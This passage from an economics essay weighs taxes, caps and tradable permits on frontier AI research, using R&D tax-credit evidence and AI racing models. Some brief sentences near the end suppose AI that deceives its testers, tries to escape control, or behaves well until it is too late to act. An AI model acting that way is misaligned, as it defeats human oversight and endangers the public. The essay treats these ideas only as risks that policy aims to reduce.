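The assumed productivity is doubtful because it depends on a guess. Gan calculates it from the AI Futures Project's example of risk falling from 75% to 40%, which he treats as the result of a one-year pause. He also assumes that developers obey the rules, and leaves competition between them to a separate paper.

### Learning before deciding

A government could also make the limit depend on what people learn about the danger. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a version of this problem in 2024. In their model, as Guerreiro and colleagues describe it, people learn about the risk of disaster over time, which gives them a reason to delay using AI.

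Suppose AI is worth $100 billion a year but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster that costs $2 trillion. If waiting a year would reveal whether the disaster was going to happen, the delay would cost $100 billion and avoid $200 billion of expected harm. But people may learn about AI only by using it. Joshua Gans found that this can justify faster adoption as long as society can reverse its decision, which it couldn't do after an irreversible disaster.

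Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit how many people can use a new product until some results are in. Suppose a product is worth $50 to each user, and is equally likely to be harmless or to do $200 of harm to other people per user. Releasing it to a million people would cost society $50 million on average. Testing it on 1,000 people would cost $50,000 on average, and if the test showed the product was harmless, a full release would be worth $50 million.

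Developers have different private beliefs about the danger, so under a tax some would test on too many people and others on too few. A limit of 1,000 users would lead them all to run the same test.

Taxes and limits are more alike than they sound. In the model, the best tax after the test is either zero, which amounts to approval, or the whole price of the product, which amounts to a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues also think taxes on actual harm work well when developers know much more than officials, both groups broadly agree about the danger, and courts can make companies pay.

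More than 50 financial regulators have set up trial schemes of this kind since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015. Most financial products can be withdrawn if the trial goes badly. In the model, a test has no value when a release can't be reversed, so the regulator approves products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. For a possible catastrophe, the regulator would have to rely on the same disputed estimates that officials would need to set a tax.

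### Tradable permits

Tradable permits limit total research, as a cap does, but also put a price on it. In the earlier example, the government would issue permits for ten units of compute. Each permit would sell for $4.5 billion if companies valued compute more than expected, and $3.5 billion if they valued it less. The companies that gained most from compute would buy the permits, so officials wouldn't have to decide which companies got them.

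Much depends on how the government hands out the permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes two ways to give them away free. Under one, called "grandfathering", a company receives permits for a fraction of its past use. At 90%, a company that used 100 units would receive permits for 90. This favours companies that have already done the most research, and gives any company that expects the scheme a reason to train more models before it starts.

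Under "benchmarking", a company receives permits based on its current output and a standard for how efficiently it should produce that output. This could reduce wasted electricity, but it would not limit dangerous research, because a company could get more permits by doing more of it.

Trading could also increase the danger even if the total stayed the same. One developer might buy all ten units and train a single model far more capable than any that ten separate companies would have trained. A permit system meant to prevent a catastrophe would therefore need a limit on each training run as well as on the total.

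A forum critic raised a different problem with cap-and-trade in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement. The critic argued that strict limits would drive some developers to set up secret laboratories, which would become harder to notice as the world's total computing capacity grew. They proposed that the authorities instead match developers of dangerous technology with safety laboratories and sponsors, for a commission on successful projects.

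One reader replied that a higher cost gives companies more reason to cheat, but that some will just do less research instead. The critic answered that the winner of the race could earn so much that somebody was bound to cheat. That may be true, but it is no reason to prefer a tax to permits, because a company that hides a unit of compute saves $4 billion whether it is avoiding a $4 billion tax or a $4 billion permit. The matching service might bring some projects into the open, but it would also make dangerous research easier to fund.

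### The defence of prices

A cap on compute requires officials to measure how much each company uses, just as a tax would. Compliance with a risk ceiling is harder to measure, because assessors have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which was the most disputed number in the corrective tax, though they don't have to put a dollar value on human life.

Officials also need more information to choose the right cap than to choose the right tax. If each unit of compute does $4 billion of harm however much companies use, the correct tax is $4 billion per unit, but the correct cap also depends on what compute is worth to companies. In the steep example, mistakenly setting the cap at 15 units instead of ten would allow $25 billion of extra harm in return for $18.75 billion of value to companies.

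A tax also gives companies a reason to keep cutting back. Under a fixed limit of ten units, a company that wants only eight has nothing to gain from reducing its use to seven, whereas under a tax it would save $4 billion in tax by doing so. Tradable permits have the same advantage, since the company could sell the ones it didn't use.

The tax in the example would raise $60 billion if companies valued compute more than expected and $20 billion if they valued it less. An auction of ten permits would raise $45 billion in the first case and $35 billion in the second. If the government gave the permits away or imposed a cap, it would raise nothing and would have to fund inspectors and safety research from other sources.

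*AI Cap-and-Trade* briefly suggests a price that depends on results. A company would pay a deposit before developing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. The government would already have the money if something went wrong, whereas damages have to be collected afterwards. But the company's incentive to prevent problems would be limited by the size of the deposit and would disappear once the period ended.

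A cap needs a penalty to enforce it, so it has the same weakness as any other ban. If the chance of detection is too low, no fine that a company could pay will deter it. The government would then need better inspections, or a way to cut off the company's chips or electricity before the training run finished.

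## Whether higher costs reduce research

A tax leaves each company to decide how much research to do, so it lowers the total only if companies cut back when research costs more. Nobody has measured that response for frontier AI. Economists have measured it for business research in general, mostly by studying the effects of tax credits that make research cheaper.

### Estimates from research tax credits

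The elasticities in these studies measure how much research responds to its after-tax cost to a company. If a company spends $100 on research and gets $20 back through lower taxes, the research costs it $80.

Economists estimate how cost affects research by studying changes in cost that come from changes in the law. Comparing companies that claim a credit with companies that don't would be misleading, because a company that plans a lot of research has more reason to claim. In *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2007) used tax changes in nine countries between 1979 and 1997, and allowed for permanent differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them at once. They found that a 10% fall in the cost of research raised the amount of research by just over 1% in the short run and just under 10% in the long run.

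In *The Effectiveness of R&D Tax Credits*, Thomson (2017) used differences between industries to estimate how research spending responds to its cost. Some industries spend more of their research money on equipment and others more on salaries. Tax laws treat the two differently, so one change in the law can raise the cost of research more in one industry than in another. Thomson's short-run elasticity is −0.5, more than double the size of earlier estimates from comparisons between countries. Studies of American companies in the 1980s, after the federal research credit began, mostly found an elasticity of about −1.

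Recent studies of individual companies find much stronger responses. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) describes several. In 2008 Britain raised the size limit below which companies qualified for a more generous tax break. One study of companies near the limit found an elasticity of −1.6, and another found −4.1. A study of the American credit found −2, and a Canadian one implied a figure between −0.7 and −4.6.

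Appelt and colleagues used records from 19 countries between 2000 and 2021 to examine why studies of companies and studies of whole countries disagree so much. One of the two main reasons they found is that, in the average country and industry, fewer than half of the companies that do research receive the tax break, so a study that assumes they all receive it will underestimate the response. Correcting this makes the estimated elasticity about 60% stronger.

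Small companies also respond much more than large ones. Large companies do most of the research even though most companies that do research are small, so an average over companies exaggerates the effect on total research. For small and medium companies that spend a relatively small share of their money on research, the elasticity was stronger than −1.5. It was weaker by 1.1 for large companies and by 0.8 for companies that do a lot of research for their size. For companies that were both, it was essentially zero.

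That description fits most frontier developers, and if the result carried over to them, a modest tax would raise money without reducing their research. But it may not carry over completely. Appelt and colleagues think that small companies respond more partly because they have trouble borrowing. A frontier developer that spends more than it earns depends on investors every year, so it may behave more like a small company than its size suggests. The gap between small and large companies also came from spending on staff and materials. Large companies responded about as much as small ones in their spending on machinery and buildings for research, and AI research needs an unusual amount of machinery.

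If a catastrophe is expected within two or three years, the short-run estimates apply, which range from about −0.1 to −0.5 in the studies of whole countries. The long-run estimate, near −1, applies once companies have had years to adjust to a tax.

### Reading the effects of subsidies in reverse

In the simplest theory, a company cares only about what research costs after tax, so adding a dollar of tax has the same effect as removing a dollar of subsidy. Hall (2020) cites some direct evidence that higher taxes reduced the quantity and quality of innovation, as measured by patents, with larger effects on companies than on individuals. But taxes and subsidies differ in ways that could make their effects unequal.

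A company may not claim a credit because of the paperwork or because it doesn't know the credit exists, but it has to pay a tax. A tax should therefore have more effect than a credit that changes the official cost by the same amount.

Companies that relabel ordinary work as research to claim a tax credit also inflate the credit's measured effect. A tax would give companies the opposite incentive, to label research as ordinary work. Recorded research would then fall by more than actual research, so officials who looked only at the records would overestimate the tax's effect.

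The biggest difference is that a credit typically changes the cost of research by perhaps a tenth or a fifth, while some of the corrective taxes worked out earlier are many times the cost of the training run. Studies of credits can't show how companies would respond to a charge that large. The companies' response may also be abrupt. The company in the earlier example spends $1 billion on a run from which it expects to gain $1.5 billion after all costs. It would go ahead under any tax below $1.5 billion, or 150% of the cost of the run, and cancel the run under any tax above that, so its elasticity is zero up to that point.

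A small industry-wide tax would first stop the training runs that companies valued least. Runs expected to put a company far ahead of its competitors would be among the last to stop.

### The American deduction change of 2022

The closest test of a higher cost comes from the United States, where Congress made research more expensive. American companies had long been able to deduct all their research spending from taxable income in the year they spent it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that this saved them $69 billion in 2021. A 2017 law ended immediate deduction from 2022 and required companies to spread their deductions for domestic research over five years. Congress included this rule mainly to make the law look cheaper, and many companies expected Congress to repeal it before it took effect.

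The law allowed only half a year's deduction in the first year, so companies spread the five years of deductions over six tax returns. The table shows the tax a profitable company saved by spending $100 on research, at the 21% federal rate.

| Year | Tax saved under the old rule | Tax saved under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 | $2.10 |
| 2 to 5 | Nothing | $4.20 each year |
| 6 | Nothing | $2.10 |
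| Total | $21.00 | $21.00 |

The total tax saving is the same, but money that arrives later is worth less. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, calculate the effect for $304 million of research, the average in their sample. The value of the tax saving falls from $63.8 million to $53.0 million, which raises the after-tax cost of the research by 4.5%. The first-year cash shortfall is much larger, because the company saves only $6.4 million that year and has to find the other $57.4 million elsewhere.

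Cowx and colleagues studied how companies responded by comparing two groups that faced nearly the same economy. The rule applied to companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, but not yet to those whose year ended in September, October or November. The study covered 1,011 companies and adjusted for differences between them, such as size, age and debt.

Research at the affected companies fell by an average of 4.5% relative to the others. The long-term cost rose by 4.5%, so the implied elasticity is about −1. Among the most research-intensive third of companies, research fell by 11.6%, which implies an elasticity of about −2.6. But some companies may have reacted to the shortage of cash instead of the long-term cost. First-year costs rose by 24%, and using that figure gives elasticities of only about −0.2 and −0.5.

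Access to cash seems to have mattered a great deal. Companies that had trouble raising money cut their research. The others largely kept theirs going and instead bought back fewer shares or invested less in buildings and equipment. This also helps explain why the results differ from those of Appelt and colleagues, who found almost no response among large, research-intensive companies. The research-intensive companies in the American study were fairly small, averaging $1.7 billion in assets, compared with $7.5 billion for all the affected companies.

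Higher costs could reduce research even at a rich AI company. In most industries, a company can protect its research by cancelling a new building, but an AI company that protects its research budget by buying fewer chips has fewer to train models with.

When Cowx and colleagues narrowed the affected group to companies that mentioned the rule's effect in their accounts, the estimated fall was the same size but no longer statistically significant. Their study also covers only one year, when some companies were still waiting for a repeal, so a permanent rule might have had a larger effect. The true rise in cost may also have been less than 4.5%. Companies that claimed the separate research credit used to have to reduce their deductions by the same amount. The Congressional Research Service's *How the “Tax Cuts and Jobs Act” (TCJA, P.L. 115-97) Changed Cost* explains that the 2017 law appears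 to have mostly ended this requirement, which offset part of the added cost. If costs rose by less, companies were more sensitive to them than the study implies.

Knowing which projects companies dropped would also help in judging a policy meant to prevent catastrophe. Cowx and colleagues found no sign that more innovative companies cut their research more than others did, but their data can't show which projects a company kept.

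*Business R&D Performance in the United States Nears $700 Billion in 2022* (Hughes) reports that American business research spending rose by 14.8% in 2022, to $692 billion. NCSES, the government's science statistics agency, puts the rise at about 6% after inflation. This growth doesn't contradict the study, which estimates what companies would have spent without the rule. Spending can rise and still grow more slowly than it would have otherwise.

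US business R&D spending rose by only 4.4% in 2023, to $722 billion, before adjusting for inflation, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. SSTI's *Growth in real business R&D expenditures comes to a halt in 2023* reports that growth stopped once inflation is taken into account. This looks like a delayed response to the tax change, but the totals are weak evidence in either direction. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* points out that some companies stopped counting spending that didn't meet the official definition of research that year, which by itself lowered the total.

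A law signed in July 2025 again lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately for tax years after 2024, according to NSF's *Section 174 updates*. They must still spread deductions for research abroad over 15 years, the Tax Foundation notes. Economists can now check whether companies increase their research by as much as they had cut it.

### Companies that make no profit

A deduction is worth less to a company that has no profit to deduct it from. Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* that between 2012 and 2016 the average company earned 41 cents in tax benefits for each dollar spent on research, worth 36 cents after accounting for the delay in using them. Young, small companies that were making losses got 23 cents.

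Withdrawing tax breaks is an unreliable way to restrain developers that make no profits, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2022 rule could affect such a company only if its revenue was large enough relative to its research spending. Under the old rule, a company that earned $100 million and spent all of it on domestic research had no taxable profit. Under the 2022 rule, it could deduct only $10 million in the first year, so it would owe 21% of $90 million, or $18.9 million, despite having no money left over. A company that earned $100 million and spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on research could deduct $120 million and would owe nothing.

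A company that spends more on research escapes a tax on profits, which is the opposite of what someone worried about dangerous research would want. A tax on the research itself would avoid this problem, because the company would owe it whether or not it made a profit.

### Research that changed direction

A penalty might reduce one kind of research and increase another. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found this in the car industry, in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They sorted patents from 80 countries into clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and dirty ones, meaning the internal combustion engine. Car makers sell in different countries, so each faces a different mix of fuel prices, which depend partly on fuel taxes.

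Companies that faced fuel prices 10% higher produced about 10% more clean patents and roughly 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies with a long history of patents on one technology, such as combustion engines, were also more likely to keep patenting it, which made the industry slower to change direction.

The result supports the idea that a charge on capability research could move some effort into safety research. But high fuel prices make drivers want electric cars, so a company that switches has something to sell. Customers have less reason to pay for a discovery that makes a model less likely to cause a catastrophe, since most of the benefit goes to people who never use the model. A tax on capability research would discourage that research without creating the same demand for safety research.

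Limits on stem-cell research are closer to a direct attempt to hold back a field. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with money from other sources. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Furman, Murray and Stern, compared the number of American papers that built on earlier stem-cell discoveries with the number expected from trends in other countries and in similar fields.

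American output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The field then recovered, led by scientists at elite universities and by Americans who worked with foreign partners. The restriction delayed research in one country by a few years, and the best-funded researchers were the first to get around it.

This is a large effect for a policy that didn't ban any research. A tax would probably affect AI developers less, because academic biologists relied on government grants, while frontier developers get their money from customers and investors. The recovery is better evidence of how AI developers would respond, since frontier developers have at least as much money and determination as an elite university.

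### When a fine increases the behaviour

A penalty can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for being at least ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

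Lateness at the six centres roughly doubled. When they dropped the fine some weeks later, it stayed at the higher level.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the wait into a service they could buy. This seems unlikely to apply to a company's financial decisions. The board in the example approved its training run despite the trillions in losses it might cause other people, so there was no guilt for a fine to remove. The explanation could apply to employees, though. An engineer who objects to a dangerous run will find it harder to persuade managers if they can answer that the company has paid for it.

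A second explanation applies more easily to AI. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared losing their place. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst consequence was small. AI developers today don't know how a government would react if they trained something reckless, and some may hold back in case it shut them down. If a law set the penalty at $1 million, they would know that the worst consequence was one they could afford.

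The experiment is a good argument against a small, symbolic penalty, especially one that replaces a vague threat of something worse. It gives no reason to think that a large fine would increase dangerous research, since a parent who owed $3,000 for being ten minutes late would presumably have arrived on time.

### How much time a reduction buys

Less research would affect the risk of catastrophe mainly by delaying dangerous AI models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a formula for the delay. It uses the model from his paper on risk ceilings, in which companies at full speed put 50% of their compute into capability research and the development period lasts 18 months.

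If companies put a share x of their compute into capability research instead, the period takes T months, where

e^(γT) = 1 + √(50% ÷ x) × (e^(18γ) − 1)

The square root appears because Gan assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the speed of research. He also assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research with a fixed share of compute gets twice as fast every year from compute growth alone. The monthly rate of this speedup is γ, and over 18 months e^(18γ) comes to 2.83.

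If companies halve their research share to 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months, which delays the result by about four months.

The delay is short because compute keeps growing. Six months after the cut, the company has twice as many chips, so 25% of its compute equals 50% of what it had before. It then has as much compute for research as it had just before the cut, and it has also done some research in the meantime. To delay the result by a year, companies would have to cut the research share from 50% to 7.7%, a reduction of about 85%.

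The table combines the formula with the elasticities above. It assumes that the elasticity stays constant as the cost rises and that every developer responds in the same way, though rivals may respond differently.

| Elasticity | Research falls if its cost rises by 10% | Delay | Research falls if its cost doubles | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 2 days | 7% | 12 days |
| −0.5 | 4.7% | 8 days | 29% | 2 months |
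| −1 | 9.1% | 16 days | 50% | 4 months |
| −2 | 17.4% | 33 days | 75% | 8.6 months |

A 10% tax delays a process that takes a year and a half by a month at most. At an elasticity of −0.5, even a tax that doubles the cost of research delays it by only two months.

Several of Gan's inputs are guesses. One of the more doubtful is that speed rises with the square root of compute, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it very much. If twice the compute meant twice the speed, halving the research share would delay the result by 5.4 months instead of 4.1.

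The length of the period depends far more on the growth of compute than on the research share. In the formula, a company that does less research buys as many chips as before and uses them for something else, but a tax on chips might also slow the growth in their number. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, Gan's equations imply that the period would last about 22.5 months even if the research share stayed at 50%. If compute stopped growing at the start, the period would last about 32 months. A tax that only slowed chip purchases could therefore lengthen the period by as much as one that halved companies' research share.

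### How high the tax would have to be

A tax also has to be large compared with what AI companies already spend and receive. Meta spent more than $57 billion on research and development last year, and tax breaks for research saved it $12.6 billion, according to The American Prospect (2026). Some of that saving is temporary, because a company can't deduct the same expense again later. Even so, a 10% tax on the whole research budget would cost Meta about $5.7 billion, less than half of what the breaks were worth that year. The tax would have to be about 22% just to cancel them.

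Existing proposals are much smaller. Virginia's electricity tax can raise at most the equivalent of about 1% of Meta's research budget in a year. Large technology companies could also pay a substantial tax out of profits. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together reported $315 billion of American profits for 2025 and paid 4.9% of that in federal corporate income tax (Gardner, 2026, *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*).

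Growth makes a fixed tax rate even less effective. Suppose a developer's revenue doubles in a year from $20 billion to $40 billion, and that without a tax it would spend half of its revenue on research. Its research would then grow from $10 billion to $20 billion. With a 20% tax introduced in the second year and an elasticity of −0.5, it would do about $18.3 billion worth of research that year, which is 9% less than without the tax but still 83% more than the year before.

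To hold research at $10 billion, the government would have to quadruple its cost with a 300% tax. If revenue doubled again the following year, the cost would have to quadruple again, to 16 times the original. At an elasticity of −1, the cost would have to double each year, and at −0.1 it would have to rise about a thousandfold each year. To stop the growth, the government would have to keep raising the tax rate for as long as the industry kept growing.

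The elasticity matters less for a charge based on the full expected harm. A company that owed $34 billion, as in the earlier example, would cancel its training run whatever the elasticity. The studies of research credits are most useful for judging taxes of 10 or 20%, which they suggest would cause a delay of days or weeks.

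## Whether a penalty makes competing firms safer

The delays in the last section depend on every developer responding to a tax in the same way. But developers also respond to each other, and some may cut safety research to keep up with their rivals. Economists have modelled this race, but none has estimated a model from AI developers' actual behaviour.

### When dearer compute makes models safer

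Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when compute becomes more expensive. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between capability research and safety research. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so one whose AI performs twice as well as its only rival's wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize, but only if no developer causes a disaster. Two equations link compute to the outcome:

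performance = k × (capability compute)^β

safety = m × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids a disaster. A score of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 10% chance of disaster. The constants k and m set the scale, while α and β measure how quickly each kind of research improves with more compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder an AI becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

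Suppose a developer halves both kinds of compute. It does less safety research, which makes its AI more dangerous, but the AI is also weaker and so easier to make safe. The second effect is larger only if

θ > α ÷ β

Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether a higher price makes identical developers safer, even after the developers change how they divide their compute. They checked this by solving the model for many combinations of values but have no general proof.

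If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. The table gives one example above the threshold and one below it, both calculated from the equations. In each example, two identical developers start with a 10% chance each of causing a disaster, which makes the combined risk 19%, and then the price of compute doubles. If a disaster happens, they lose only the prize.

| | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
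| Change in capability compute | −44% | −52% |
| Change in safety compute | −56% | −46% |
| Chance of disaster before the price rise | 19% | 19% |
| Chance of disaster after it | 16.5% | 21.1% |

When θ is 2, the developers cut safety research more than capability research and still become safer, because weaker AI is so much easier to control. When θ is 0.5, they shift their spending towards safety but become more dangerous. A government therefore couldn't use safety budgets to tell whether a compute tax had worked. The effect is small in both cases, even though the price of compute has doubled.

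Nobody has measured θ for the dangers that would justify such a tax. People who fear a loss of control have some reason to think it is high, since an AI that can deceive its testers is harder to make safe than one that can't. It may be low or even negative for self-driving cars, because customers want a car that is both capable and safe. Jensen and colleagues point to a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger. That finding is weak evidence about whether a much more capable model would try to escape control.

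A government could instead tax only the compute that developers use for capability research. Jensen and colleagues don't consider this tax, but in their model it would make developers safer whenever θ is above zero, at least if each starts with less than a one-in-three chance of disaster. In the example with θ at 0.5, doubling the price of capability compute but not safety compute reduces the chance of disaster from 19% to about 17%. Developers cut capability compute by 48% and safety compute by only 8%.

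This result is much more encouraging than the example in the first section, where a charge on capability spending led two rivals to cut safety research by 68%. Those rivals had fixed budgets, so the tax left them less to spend, whereas the developers in this model can spend as much as they like. Real developers are probably in between, because they can raise more money from investors but not an unlimited amount.

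### Taxing some developers more than others

A government might want to charge careful developers less. In the model, this reduces risk if it makes one developer's compute so much cheaper than its rivals' that they can't compete. That developer can then use its spare compute for safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero.

Unless θ is low, a modest discount for one developer at first makes a disaster more likely, for much the same reason that cheaper compute for everyone does. Jensen and colleagues also find that helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety often makes things worse, because its less careful rival takes fewer precautions to keep up. The result for very large advantages depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that could earn more from a better AI would keep improving it even with no rival left.

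### Why developers don't slow down by themselves

Jensen and colleagues leave out time, so a tax in their model can't delay anything. Gan's model of racing, which supplied the formula for delays in the last section, lets each developer choose how fast to go. It does this by choosing a share of its compute for capability research, and it tries to maximise

S × e^(−rT) × (B + p × Π)

S is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out every developer. T is the number of months the developer takes to build AI that outperforms top experts, and r is the monthly rate at which future money loses value. B is what the developer keeps whoever wins the race. Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning it.

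A head start raises a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In Gan's main example, which has three developers, one that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time. The prize is worth three times B, so when all three are level, half of each developer's expected value comes from the chance of winning.

Suppose one of the three developers considers taking a month longer. The delay would make a catastrophe less likely, but it would lower the developer's expected value by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win. Gan uses V for the reduction in total hazard if all three take a month longer. Total hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, which for small risks is about the same as the probability of a catastrophe in that period. One developer acting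 alone achieves only a third of V, so it accepts the delay only if V is at least about 8.3% (three times 2.75%).

For N developers, the race settles at the speed where

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the example κ is 7.5% and π is 0.50, so V is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.50.

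A rule that slowed all three together would leave their chances of winning unchanged. They would lose only 0.25% from the delay, so they would accept it if V was at least 0.25%. If a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by 5%, it would be worth 20 times what they lost, yet none of them would delay alone.

The table shows how this affects the race, using the AI Futures Project's 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. "No reward for speed" means the prize goes to a randomly chosen developer.

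| | Racing | No reward for speed | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for capability research | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Months to reach the end point | 18 | 55 | 69 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 75% | 12% | 6% |

Gan sets the common rule at the speed that maximises the developers' combined profits, ignoring everyone else's losses. So even companies that cared only about money would almost stop capability research if each could be sure the others would too. This may be one reason some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on competing.

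Gan calculated the 8.3% rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing developers use half their compute for capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. When he starts from a 25% risk at full speed, developers need V to be only 1.7%, which is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, and removing the reward for speed reduces it to about 10%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50% share, because impatience alone would lead them to choose a larger one.

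### Restraint by one developer and rules about safety

If one of the three developers alone slows to the common-rule speed, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A penalty that bound only one frontier developer would probably also reduce risk much less than one that bound all three.

How rivals respond to one developer's restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times B, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's example, the prize is exactly three times B, so the rivals don't respond to a small change.

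Governments could require more safety research without limiting speed, but developers in the model respond by racing harder. If every developer raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the share used for capability research rises from 50% to 75%, which is all the remaining compute. The risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%, whereas it would be 4.1% under a common rule with the same amount of safety research.

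Better safety methods have a similar drawback, because developers would use the extra safety to go faster. If each month of safety research taught them 25% more, the risk would fall to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% once they sped up. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in his model it may make research safer but won't slow the race.

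### What different taxes would do to the race

Gan doesn't apply his model to taxes. The results here follow from his equations but are not in his paper.

A tax that takes the same share of everything the developers end up with does not change their incentives. If the government takes 50% of both B and the prize, every plan is worth half as much, so the best plan stays the same. This would be true even at 90%. Equal public stakes in every developer would also leave their incentives unchanged, unless the government used its votes to slow them down or the stakes made it harder for them to raise money.

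A tax on the prize alone makes winning less important. If the government takes two-thirds of the prize, the prize falls from three times B to B, which lowers π from 0.50 to 0.25. The hurdle for a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 4.5%, developers cut their research share to about 8%, and the risk falls to 48.7%.

| Tax | Hurdle for a month's delay | Research share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
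| None | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Any equal share of B and the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Two-thirds of the prize | 4.5% | 8% | 48.7% |
| The whole prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |

If the risk at full speed is 25%, taking two-thirds of the prize lowers the hurdle from 1.7% to about 1.2%.

In this model, a tax on the winner's windfall profits slows the race, because developers hurry to win that windfall. The tax would still not reduce research, as earlier sections argued, since it leaves the investment profitable. It would also be hard to apply, because tax officials would have to distinguish profits earned by being first from profits earned by having a good product. And developers would have to believe, years in advance, that the government would collect the tax from what might by then be the most powerful company in the world.

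The research share in the model is also extremely sensitive to the reward for a head start. Halving the reward cuts the share to 8%, while doubling it raises the share to 95%, the model's maximum. Real companies have employees, contracts and data centres that they can't adjust so easily, and the studies of research tax credits found no response close to this large.

A third possibility is to charge developers for arriving early. To make each developer act as if a common rule applied, the charge has to equal a third of the gap between 8.3% and 0.25%, because each counts only a third of the hazard. This is about 2.7% of the developer's expected value for every month it arrives before the target date of 69 months. A developer that expected to be worth $1 trillion would pay about $27 billion for arriving one month early. If it arrived after 18 months, it would lose about 74% of its value to the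 charge. With a 25% risk at full speed, the charge would be only about 0.5% a month.

That rate removes the gain from going slightly faster than the common rule, but nobody has proved that some quite different plan wouldn't do better. Two checks are encouraging. If its rivals waited the full 69 months, a developer that arrived after 18 months would lose about 64% of its expected value overall, and one that arrived after 55 months would lose about 4%. The charge also has to end at the target date, because a developer that kept saving 2.7% for every further month of delay would do best to put off finishing indefinitely.

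This charge corrects only for the harm that developers do to each other. A tax that also accounted for harm to the rest of the population, like the corrective tax worked out earlier, would be far higher. Gan's model leaves out the cost of compute, so it can't be used to judge an ordinary compute tax.

### Sanctions, rewards and liability

Developers could also penalise each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates a race in which each developer either follows safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. Developers tend to copy whichever approach has been more successful. Careful developers can slow down a reckless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but they also slow themselves down by doing so.

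If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance that recklessness ends in disaster. Below 33%, the developers as a group do better by being reckless. Above 78%, they learn to be careful without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful but end up reckless, because a reckless developer beats a careful one to the prize.

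Sanctions reduce recklessness in this middle range, and they can work even when they slow the careful developer as much as the reckless one. Rewards, which make careful developers faster, usually work less well there. Han and colleagues warn that very effective sanctions also suppress recklessness when the risk is below 33%, and they call this over-regulation. They therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is.

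That advice doesn't apply to catastrophes. In their model, the only loss from a disaster is the reckless developer's winnings, so the 33% figure leaves out any harm to outsiders. A 30% chance of a disaster that might kill everyone would be far too high. A reward that makes careful developers faster could also bring dangerous AI sooner, and their model doesn't include that harm.

They also tried a penalty closer to a fine, under which a reckless developer that is caught loses everything it earned in that round. This made no difference to the results, because the final prize is worth 10,000 and the whole market in each round is worth 4. A fine based on a company's current sales could fail for the same reason if the company expects winning the race to be worth far more.

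*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about liability. Its model has a "suicide region", where competition makes companies deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money on it. Well-designed liability still deters them, because small disasters and extinction result from the same failure to control an AI. A company that takes care to prevent a disaster it would have to pay for also makes extinction less likely. This reasoning resembles Weil's argument for punitive damages, and has the same weakness if the most dangerous AI behaves well until it is too late to sue.

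### Where the models agree

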